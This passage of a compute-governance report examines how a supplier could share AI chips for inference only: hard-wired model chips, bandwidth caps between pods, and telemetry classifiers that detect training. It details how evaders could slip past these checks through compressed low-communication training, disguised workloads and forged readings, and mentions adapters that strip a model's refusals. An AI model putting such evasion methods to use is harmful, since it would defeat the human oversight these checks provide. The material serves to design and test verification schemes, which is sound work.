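The HC1 uses its SRAM to store the context of conversations and small additions to the model called low-rank adapters, or LoRAs. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices, and the chip adds their combined output to that of a fixed weight matrix. A typical square matrix in Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has two matrices of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 numbers in total. Adapters of that rank throughout the model have about 42 million numbers and take up 84 MB at 16 bits each.

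A hospital could use an adapter to make the model better at medical notes, and a ministry could use one for official correspondence in a local language. Training an adapter normally requires a backward pass through the whole model, so the recipient would do it on another machine with a copy of the weights. For an open model of this size, one ordinary AI chip is enough. An adapter could also remove the model's trained refusals. To prevent this, the supplier could build the chip to accept only adapters it had signed, but the recipient would then need the supplier's approval for each one.

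The stored context limits the chip more than the adapters do. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 0.13 MB per token at 16 bits, so 1 GB would hold fewer than 8,000 tokens across all the conversations on the chip, and adapters would reduce that. Storing the context at lower precision would make room for somewhat more tokens, but a recipient that wanted AI agents to read long reports or large code bases would still find the HC1's memory restrictive.

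Bajic acknowledges that the model wired into the HC1 gives worse answers than the same model on an ordinary GPU, because the chip uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next chip, the HC2.

### What a new model costs and how fast it ages

Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas can therefore reuse most of the masks, and a factory could in principle make unfinished wafers in advance and add the last layers when an order arrives. Taalas claims that customers can go from weights to working cards in two months, according to The Next Platform. *Defying Moore* says developing a new chip typically takes about 18 months, and OpenAI says it took Jalapeño from design to production in nine months.

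Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that getting a custom chip for a model in reasonable volume costs one hundredth as much as training the model. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the chip would cost $10 million. A wealthy recipient could pay this every year, though a poor one might have to share a design with its neighbors.

So far the delays have been much longer than two months. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison 2026) dates the model on the HC1 to July 2024, 19 months before the chip appeared in February 2026. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* also notes that the model was old at launch. Taalas had to develop its whole method during that time, so a second model should take less time. The more lasting problem is that the model ages while the chip is in use. Even with a two-month turnaround, a recipient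 that keeps its chips for three years would end up with a model more than three years old.

Belfield's estimates for GPT-4 and for 2030 imply that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 3.7 a year. At that rough rate, the leading models after three years would have had about 50 times as much training compute as the model wired into the chip. Better prompts and adapters could recover some of the difference, though probably not most of it. The Next Platform argues that this gap matters less because major releases are becoming less frequent and users grow attached to old models. That may be true for a chatbot, but it is a weak argument for a state that needs AI to find flaws in its software before attackers do.

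### Frontier models in useful numbers

No hard-wired chip yet runs a frontier model. Taalas calls the HC1 a "technology demonstrator". The HC2 should hold about 20 billion parameters, and Taalas planned to deploy a frontier model on a group of HC2s in the winter of 2026. The newsletter aicentral predicted that the HC2 would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 and called running one model across many chips a categorically harder engineering problem.

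Taalas has published a speed of 12,000 tokens per second per user for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, on 30 chips. Zuhair reports this figure in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*, without confirmation that Taalas had run the model on real hardware. It almost certainly hadn't, because DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and each chip would have to hold about 22 billion of them, nearly three times what fits on an HC1.

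If the figure proves accurate, a country would need few chips. Suppose again that 10 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, or about 1.2 million tokens per second in total on average. At 12,000 tokens per second for each group of 30 chips, serving one user at a time, that takes 97 groups, or about 2,900 chips, and busy hours would require a few times more. About 70 HC1 chips could serve the same average number of tokens, though with a much smaller model. Neither chip needs stacked memory or advanced packaging, two of the scarcer inputs to ordinary AI chips, so a supplier could make them without competing for either.

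Each of the large model's 30 chips holds a different part of the weights, so each needs its own pair of masks. The country would order only about 100 copies of each design, not counting extras for busy hours. A trillion-parameter model would need 50 designs. Kharya's cost estimate assumes reasonable volumes, which suggests that suppliers would offer a few standard models to many countries, leaving recipients with even less choice.

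Who owns these chips may matter more than how they are engineered. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. That gives Taalas's method a much better chance of reaching volume production. But AMD (2026) said in August that it planned to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, which can train models. A supplier that wanted only the hard-wired part would have to order it separately. Jalapeño is even less available because OpenAI is keeping it for internal use, though Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*, reports that the company has not ruled out a wider rollout.

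### Whether a recipient should accept

A hard-wired chip gives the supplier the best assurance of any hardware it could hand over. The recipient cannot train the model on it, load a better one, or correct a serious flaw except through an adapter. The recipient can still use the chip's output as training data for other models. The supplier also chooses which model to build into the chip and when to offer the next one, so it can set the capability gap almost directly.

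The recipient gains some independence. Once the chips arrive, they can work without a connection to the supplier, and the supplier can't withdraw or change the model. For translation, transcription and routine paperwork, a government may prefer a dependable old model to a better one that a foreign company can switch off. For scientific research or cyber defense, the tradeoff looks poor, and a recipient would have good reason to insist on access to newer models as well.

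Programmable chips have the opposite trade-off. The recipient can choose, update and fine-tune its models, but the chips do little more than delay training until the recipient writes the software for it. A chip built only for transformers falls somewhere between the two, though nobody outside Etched can say exactly where.

### Checking that a chip is what its maker says

How much inspection an agreement needs depends on who makes the chips. A supplier that exports its own design knows what is in it. In a treaty between rivals, each side would have to check chips the other made, and would suspect hidden functions.

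Inspectors can, at least in principle, verify an inference-only claim that rests on missing circuits, but not one that rests on missing software, because the software could be on another computer. A laboratory would take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph the layers with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the declared design. If 1% of a large shipment were secretly different, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The laboratory would destroy every chip it examined, so this method suits shipments of many thousands of chips better than shipments of a few hundred expensive ones.

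Hard-wired chips should be easier to inspect than others. Once inspectors had approved the chip layers that are the same for every model, they would need to study only the two new layers for each model in detail and quickly check that the rest had not changed. They could also test every chip without damaging it, by giving it set prompts and comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. This could reveal the wrong weights but not an extra circuit that stays inactive until someone turns it on. Inspectors would also need Taalas to disclose the method it now keeps secret. Nobody seems to have tried any of this on a hard-wired AI chip.

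The features that help an inspector examine the chip could also help someone steal the model. Hobbyists have read the contents of old mask ROMs through microscopes, and a state laboratory could attempt the same on a modern chip, knowing to look in the two layers that change from model to model. If it succeeded, it could fine-tune the extracted model on other hardware. The supplier loses nothing if the chip holds an open model like Llama, since anyone can download the weights, but it would be handing over a physical copy if it wired in its own unreleased frontier model.

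## Limits on the connections between chips

A supplier can also leave the chips as they are and limit the connections between them. Chips within a pod, a group that can hold and run one copy of a large model, keep their fast links. A cap on traffic between pods lets text through but makes exchanging gradients extremely slow. The recipient can load new models as they appear, which a hard-wired chip doesn't allow. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this approach.

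### From fixed sets to bandwidth caps

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed an early version called a "fixed set" in 2024. The manufacturer would link a small number of chips tightly and make it hard to connect them to any others. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets as one way to make exports less useful for prohibited purposes.

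Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea for chips already in data centers. A network device at the edge of each pod would have a physical switch between an ordinary speed of about 400 gigabits per second and a slow one of 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the switch on random visits and watch it by camera in between, without seeing the recipient's models, code or data. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of training. They rate the whole scheme as highly feasible within two years.

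A recipient that breaks with the supplier could quickly rewire a capped data center, so the cap lasts only as long as the inspectors have access. A fixed set of chips needs no inspectors after delivery, but the manufacturer has to block every connection out of the box. That includes the slots for ordinary network cards that AI servers normally have, because ordinary Ethernet is fast enough to train over.

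### How much data each job has to move

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per gradient, each copy of the model has to send 1.34 TB and receive the same amount at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the combined traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second. A pod of 72 chips serving the same model handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which requires about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second at 2 bytes per token. Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic as inference. Scher and Thiergart get a ratio of 1.5 million for Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because they assume that each chip serves far fewer tokens.

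Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 MB/s. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, which would take about 23 days to transfer at that speed. A developer who exchanged full gradients at every training step would wait that long each time.

An honest recipient would also wait 23 days to load a new model. Scher and Thiergart would solve this by opening the switch occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, but an open switch also lets gradients out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading weights from a server that the inspectors trust. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction. A supplier could therefore make the link fast inward and keep it slow outward.

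The published caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and Thiergart's cap is 1 megabit per second (125 kB/s) for a pod of 128 chips, while Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* recommends 125 MB/s for a pod of 72. Lucid Computing leaves room for images, encryption and long conversations that users resend with each new message, whereas Scher and Thiergart count only the tokens. A cap ten times higher lets a cheating developer exchange gradients ten times faster, but even 1 MB/s would be slightly too low for the DeepSeek-R1 pod at full speed unless the operator compressed the text.

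### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured traffic on real hardware, in a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server represented a pod. A small program on each server counted the bytes crossing the link and reported them every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged the readings over five minutes.

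| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B and of a small mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training of Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | Almost none, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Text from Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Images from Stable Diffusion XL, one every two seconds | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Five-second videos from Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

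The data rates of ordinary training and text generation differed by a factor of more than 100,000, so a limit of 1 MB/s easily separated them. Image generation came much closer to the limit. Two old chips making one image every two seconds used 70% of it, and a pod with 72 newer chips would far exceed it. The supplier would have to either raise the limit for such pods, which would also help anyone training on them, or supervise them in some other way. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many pods text-only for this reason.

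DiLoCo is the best-known method of low-communication training. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without exchanging data with the other groups. The groups then share the total change in their weights, average it, and continue from the same model. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alarm for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour, and the bursts of traffic from the exchanges were easy to detect.

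This is weak evidence that the cap would stop a serious evader, because the test used a basic form of DiLoCo that sent each update in a burst. With the best published compression, an update for an 8-billion-parameter model is only about 220 MB. Sending it at just under 1 MB/s takes about four minutes, and a few such exchanges an hour would set off neither alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge they don't know whether someone could complete a dangerous training run with much less traffic than they saw.

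The paper lists other limitations. The tests used four chips and small models, far from the scale of a production data center. The monitoring program ran on the same servers it monitored, so their owner could easily make it report false numbers, and it watched only the connections the researchers expected to use. An evader could also send data between the 15-second samples and go undetected until the hourly total revealed it. Loading a model exceeded the limit in every inference test, so an operator would need an exception for it.

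Better hardware could fix some of this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 the engineering company Amodo built a prototype that uses a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, to limit the bandwidth of a single server tray. A server's owner would find it harder to tamper with this separate processor than with a program on the server. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a companion device that records a fingerprint of everything crossing a link, for schemes that check the content of the traffic and not just its volume.

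### How quickly training needs less traffic

The best published compression comes from the largest model known to have been pretrained over the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 1/64 of its weight changes, rounded to 2 bits each. It added whatever it had left out to the next update, so small changes accumulated until they were large enough to send. Each update, including the information on which weights the changes applied to, took about 0.22 bits per weight, or 1/146 of a full 32-bit update.

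Exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. Uploading an update of this size, about 2 GB, should take about twice that long at the stated 110 megabits per second, so some connections were probably faster. Each participant uploaded about 1.6 MB per second averaged over a whole round, not much more than the proposed cap. It downloaded far more because it fetched every other participant's update, but a central server could reduce this by adding the updates together before sending them.

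The estimates below apply these methods to a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with a cap of 1 MB/s in each direction, to show roughly how much protection remains. They assume that each training step takes 10 seconds and that a server outside the pods combines the updates and returns the result with the same compression.

| Method | Data per exchange, each way | Time to send it | Training time between exchanges | Slowdown |
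|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients at every step | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 10 seconds | About 134,000 times |
| Full updates every 500 steps | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 83 minutes | About 270 times |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 30 steps | 18 GB | 5 hours | 5 minutes | About 60 times |
| The same compression, every 500 steps | 18 GB | 5 hours | 83 minutes | About 4 times |

Nobody has published a large training run that combines the two methods as in the last row, and such a run would probably produce a worse model. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments in which a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained almost normally with exchanges every 125 steps, but less well with exchanges every 500 steps. A 60-fold slowdown would still deter almost anyone, but a state with plenty of chips might accept a fourfold one.

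Participants in INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run from December 2024, exchanged 8 bits per weight every 100 steps, or 0.08 bits per weight per step. Covenant-72B needed about 0.007, an elevenfold reduction in 15 months. Ordinary training at 16 bits uses about 2,200 times as much as Covenant-72B. Scher and Thiergart allowed in 2024 for a reduction of 10,000 times, so their cap still has some margin. But at the same pace, the remaining factor of 60 in the table would disappear in about two years. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and further compression may prove harder, but a supplier shouldn't rely on a fixed cap for a ten-year agreement.

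The runs are still small. By the 6ND rule, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Consilience, a 2025 run with 40 billion parameters, took about 2.9 × 10^23, and Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, nearly 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. This comparison is weak evidence of what a state could do, because these projects had only the chips that participants contributed, a few hundred at most.

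Large companies are developing the same methods for their own reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a system designed to keep training going when hardware breaks. Groups of chips never wait for one another, so a failure in one group doesn't stop the rest, and they exchange the model one fragment at a time. Google reports that the resulting models, including mixture-of-experts models, perform about as well as models trained the ordinary way. The system also makes training harder for an inspector to detect, because data moves between groups in a steadier flow instead of the large bursts that gave DiLoCo away.

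### What a low cap would cost an evader

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how cheaply somebody could train a model within about two years on many small groups of chips, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. For a run of 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 took, the hardware would cost $13 million if each group had a connection of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, and $119 million at 30 megabits. At 10 megabits, which is just above the proposed 1 MB/s, the cost would jump to $2.8 billion, most of it for chips that sit idle waiting for data.

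These results favor a strict cap, although Rahman based the simulator on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 groups. The results also show why a cap at home broadband speeds would achieve little.

A supplier that knows where its pods are can cap the bandwidth of every cable leaving them. Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps ineffective, because an evader could hide the chips in ordinary buildings and buy ordinary internet connections, but that objection applies to chips nobody knows about. The supplier also has to keep track of where the chips are, because pods regain most of their value for training if the recipient moves them out of the capped data center.

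A limit on pod size should cover memory as well as speed. MIRI's draft treaty required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but a cluster of slower chips could stay under that threshold and still have a lot of memory. Such a cluster would be well suited to DiLoCo, in which each group of chips must hold a full copy of the model and its training state. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 GB of fast memory per unregistered cluster. It estimates that this nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many sites.

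### Models too large for one pod

DiLoCo doesn't work in its usual form when a model's training state is too big for one pod. The developer then has to split the model's layers among pods (pipeline parallelism) and pass the intermediate results for every token from one pod to the next. Scher and Thiergart consider a model spread over 128 pods, where each pod passes on only 5,000 numbers per token. Their cap of 125 kB/s would limit training to 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise that to 1,250, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B.

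Researchers have begun to compress this traffic too. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) reports that chips could stay busy more than 97% of the time over links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. Its experiments used a 512-million-parameter model and compressed the intermediate results by up to about 90%, so the method would need to improve a lot to work under a cap of 1 megabit per second.

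Lucid Computing bases its design on the memory problem. It estimates that the largest current models have about 6 trillion parameters and considers an attempt to train a model ten times that size. At 8 bytes per parameter, half the usual requirement, the training state would take 480 TB. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has about 13.5 TB of fast memory, so a single copy of the training state would need 36 racks. Lucid Computing would also install a router that sends each request to a random pod, so that one pod couldn't reliably reach the pod holding the next layers. It estimates that, even with its generous cap, the training run would need at least 350 times as many chips or take at least 350 times as long.

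That figure is tentative because Lucid Computing produced the analysis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and has not yet built the system or tried to attack it. The analysis also seems to assume that each rack runs at twice the 8-bit speed it reaches in normal training, and correcting this would lower the estimate to about 175. Even without that correction, Lucid Computing estimates that the penalty could fall to about 25 if the recipient could choose which pods each router served, so it wants auditors to reshuffle the pods regularly.

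Random routing also makes inference more expensive. A new message usually reaches a pod that hasn't stored the earlier ones, which then has to process the whole conversation again. AI agents would have to run their web searches and programs on machines outside the pods. A recipient might accept these drawbacks in a treaty that binds everyone, but would have less reason to accept them from a supplier that kept its own data centers unrestricted.

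### What one isolated pod can still train

Even a perfect cap doesn't affect training inside a pod. A pod of 72 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second and running at 40% of peak speed, does

72 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations a year.

| Training run | Operations | Time on one such pod |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.5 months |
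| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9 years |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 29 years |
| Lucid Computing's example of a future frontier run | 10^27 | 440 years |

8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, would roughly halve these times. The pod also has enough memory for V3's training state, which takes about 10.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. One isolated pod could therefore reproduce one of the best open models of late 2024 in about nine months, though it could not come close to training the frontier models of 2026.

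This boundary will move, because better algorithms reduce the compute that training requires. Rahman cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed to reach a given result in pretraining by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a pod could train a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much compute today. The supplier would benefit from the same algorithms, so its lead might hold, but a cap meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach would gradually fail.

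A recipient with a thousand pods could also train a thousand separate models. Nobody has yet published a way to combine many pod-sized models into one that matches a single large model, but the isolated pods would still be very useful for research. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that much of an AI company's computing goes into experiments rather than final training runs, and many experiments fit in one pod. Most fine-tuning does too, and reinforcement learning needs little traffic between pods even when it uses many of them. The cap therefore mainly protects the supplier's lead in the largest pretraining runs.

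### Whether pods have to keep growing

Mixture-of-experts models could weaken the cap because they require larger pods. A pod has to hold all of a model's experts, which are blocks of weights, not just the few that each token uses. Operators spread the experts over many chips so that each chip can serve many users with the few experts it holds. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes generating answers on units of 320 H800 chips. At 40% of peak speed, such a unit does about 4 × 10^24 operations a year, so it could train V3 in about ten months.

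DeepSeek chose that size for efficiency. At 8 bits the model takes up 671 GB, which just fits on a single server with eight H20s. A supplier could therefore insist on smaller pods, though the recipient would then pay more for each token.

Commercial designs are moving toward larger systems. Nvidia now offers a rack of 256 specialized inference chips that works alongside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle the prompt and the stored context, while the other rack runs the experts. The two racks have to exchange data as they generate each token, so both would have to be in the same pod. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) reports that network bandwidth has roughly doubled every two years, and promotes links that join racks and even data centers. Some services use fast links to move a conversation's stored context between racks. For Llama 3 70B, the context for 10,000 tokens is about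 3.3 GB, which would take nearly an hour to move under a cap of 1 MB/s.

However, pods with more chips can't always do more training. Nvidia's 256 inference chips have only 128 GB of memory between them, enough for the training state of a model with 8 billion parameters. A pod's capacity for training depends on its total arithmetic and memory, which vary enormously among the products on sale. The figures below for the last three come from Rahman's list of standard pods.

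| Pod | Chips | Memory | Operations in a year at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s | 72 | 6.9 TB | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 13.8 TB | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia DGX H100 SuperPOD | 256 | 20 TB | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 851 TB | 5.2 × 10^25 |

In about 15 months, a full TPU v5p pod could do as much computation as GPT-5's training run used, so limiting the connections between the pod and other chips would do almost nothing to prevent training. No current model needs nearly that many chips for inference. A model with 6 trillion parameters fits in one GB200 rack at 8 bits per parameter, with memory left for conversations.

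The H20 row suggests that it would be better to combine the cap with a chip like the H20. Large mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic per token, which is roughly the balance the H20 offers. A capped pod of 72 H20s could hold several copies of DeepSeek-R1 in memory, but would need about 25 years to train DeepSeek-V3. The recipient would have to accept slow processing of long prompts, but the supplier would no longer depend on the cap alone to prevent training.

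## Recognizing training from power, memory and other telemetry

Slow chips and capped networks make training harder, but they don't show whether a recipient is attempting it. A supplier could check by monitoring each chip's telemetry, meaning physical readings such as power draw, memory use and temperature, while the recipient's prompts, code and weights stay private. Researchers have found that this works very well on ordinary workloads and less well on disguised ones. It doesn't work if the recipient can forge the readings.

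### Records that cloud companies already keep

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies sort their customers' work into categories such as training and inference. For billing, cloud companies already record which hardware each customer rents and for how long. Interviews with six providers indicated that they often also collect data on how busy the chips are and how servers communicate, which helps them run the service efficiently.

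Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out in several of these records at once. It would occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them about equally busy throughout, move data between them in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. Earlier classifiers had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but on jobs that were probably more uniform than a cloud company's real traffic. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested that customers declare what they run, and that providers check the declarations with a classifier and investigate doubtful cases.

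The number of chips is the simplest of these clues, but it helps little with inference-only sharing. The recipient has a legitimate reason to hold many chips, so the monitor has to judge by how the chips behave.

### Why training looks different

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that no disguise can remove the extra energy that training needs, which is three times as much per token as inference, because anyone who trains on a given number of tokens has to use that energy at some point.

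However, the monitor measures only power, and a chip reading prompts at full speed can draw about as much as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in the number of operations per byte fetched from memory. Of the 286 configurations of non-training work they tried on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

Total energy use is a weak guide too. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation could fit into a power record without contradicting the operator's declaration. On Nvidia's A100, the hidden work could in the worst case reach 116% of what the chip can do at full speed in the declared number format. With a schedule they ran on real chips, the figure was at least 41%. The limit is loose because the energy one operation uses varies widely with the number format and the data.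 Under the strictest conditions they considered, in which the inspector can also rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%.

The order of the work is a better sign of training. Each training cycle ends with an optimizer update, which mostly moves data through memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. Inference has no such cycle. Memory use can also differ. In training, it rises soon after the program starts, as weights, gradients and optimizer state fill the memory, and then stays level. In inference, it rises and falls with the stored context of conversations, although serving software that reserves memory in advance can hide this difference.

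### From readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals from the chip once a second: processor activity, memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data rates to and from the host computer. Nvidia's standard management software reports all nine without measurably slowing the chip.

A program then cuts the readings into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, so each window contains about 270 numbers. From these it calculates 166 features. Of these, 117 are simple summaries of each signal, such as its average, its highest value and how much it varies. Another 15 measure how closely processor activity, memory use and power each match their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. If power dips every 10 seconds, readings 10 seconds apart match closely, so the 10-second feature for power is high. The rest include how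 fast memory fills up and how much of the time the chip is idle.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that a computer builds from labeled examples. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. Averaging the trees' results gives a probability that the chip is training. Whoever runs the monitor chooses the probability at which it flags a chip. A regulator looking for secret training would set this threshold lower than a cloud company that didn't want to accuse its customers.

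For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests in sequence. The first identifies whether the work is AI, and the second separates training from inference. The second forest uses only the patterns of power and memory over time, not their absolute levels, so it depends less on the particular chip and model.

### What the tests found

Rahman and Tajdari, who published their results in June 2026, recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 hours of chip time, on nine Nvidia GPU models ranging from a laptop card to the B200. The chips were training in 867 of the runs, and the researchers had disguised the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 were idle chips or other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

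The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows from runs that were not in its training data. It detected 98.9% of the windows that came from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in the data used to build it. Rahman and Tajdari built it with data from eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. It classified all undisguised work correctly on eight of them and more than 99% correctly on the B200. A classifier built with data from a single consumer card often did worse than chance on data-center chips, so a supplier would need examples from a range of hardware. The study includes no chips from AMD, Huawei or Google.

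The tests used at most eight chips in one server, which is small compared with a national inference service. They also didn't include a service that answers many users at once, which is what an honest recipient would mostly run. The 3.06% could therefore be higher or lower in practice.

The listed workloads do not include reinforcement-learning rollouts either. A chip generating rollouts does the same computation as a chip answering users, so a classifier has little physical basis for flagging it.

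### When the operator hides the training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing classifier detected it, and then retrained the classifier. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected.

| Round | Classifier from the round before | Retrained, on a disguise it had not seen | Retrained, on disguises it had seen |
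|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knew how the classifier worked | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

Across all 20 families of disguise, the retrained classifier detected an average of 92.2% of training that used a disguise it hadn't seen. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. This second result matters more to a supplier because nobody can train a frontier model on a single chip.

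Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage. The middle column supports this but somewhat overstates the advantage, because the classifier had been retrained on other disguises from the same round. If a state invented an entirely new kind of disguise, the classifier would perform more like the one in the first column, which sometimes missed more than 90% of the training. The supplier would have to keep looking for new disguises itself and keep the details of its classifier secret.

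### Readings that the owner can forge

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption in a rented data center, where the provider reads the signals on its own machines and the customer controls only the programs it runs there. A recipient that owns the chips also controls the software that passes the readings on. While the chips train, it could send the supplier readings recorded during earlier inference, and improving the classifier would not prevent this deception.

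Rahman and Tajdari list three protections the hardware would need to provide. The recipient's software must not be able to change the readings before they leave the chip. The chip must sign each set of readings together with a fresh number from the supplier, so that old readings can't be passed off as new. The chip must also check at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant paths for the readings and trustworthy monitoring firmware do not yet exist. For chips in the recipient's own buildings, the 98.2% is therefore a forecast of what telemetry could achieve once that hardware exists.

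In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) asked what an outsider can learn when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. In their method, an outside computer sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with something else. They also tested memory by filling 60 GB of an H100 with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, requesting a calculation that needs the data. If the data had been moved to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the answer came more than a third of a second later. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the test data, and the delay revealed its presence.

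These tests show how busy or how full a chip is, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss something. The continuous puzzles also use power and slow down the recipient's models, and the memory test takes up memory the models need. The tests may work best as an occasional check on the ordinary readings. If the telemetry shows an idle chip but answers to the tests keep arriving late, somebody is probably forging the telemetry.

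### Meters that belong to the inspector

An inspector can measure electricity outside the chip without relying on the recipient's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. The dip in power during the optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

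Gargiulo and Kulp also tested the classifier on four ways of disguising training, each absent from its training data at the time. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% on the four AI models for which they report a slowdown, so even a successful evader would need considerably more chips or time.

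Their inference runs only processed prompts and never generated text. Processing prompts is the part of inference that most resembles training, so this was a hard test in one respect. But it didn't cover inference that generates text, which is the most common kind, or rollouts.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a monitor that learns the permitted work and flags everything else, rather than learning to recognize training. On one H200 it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the hidden training was not adapted to this particular monitor.

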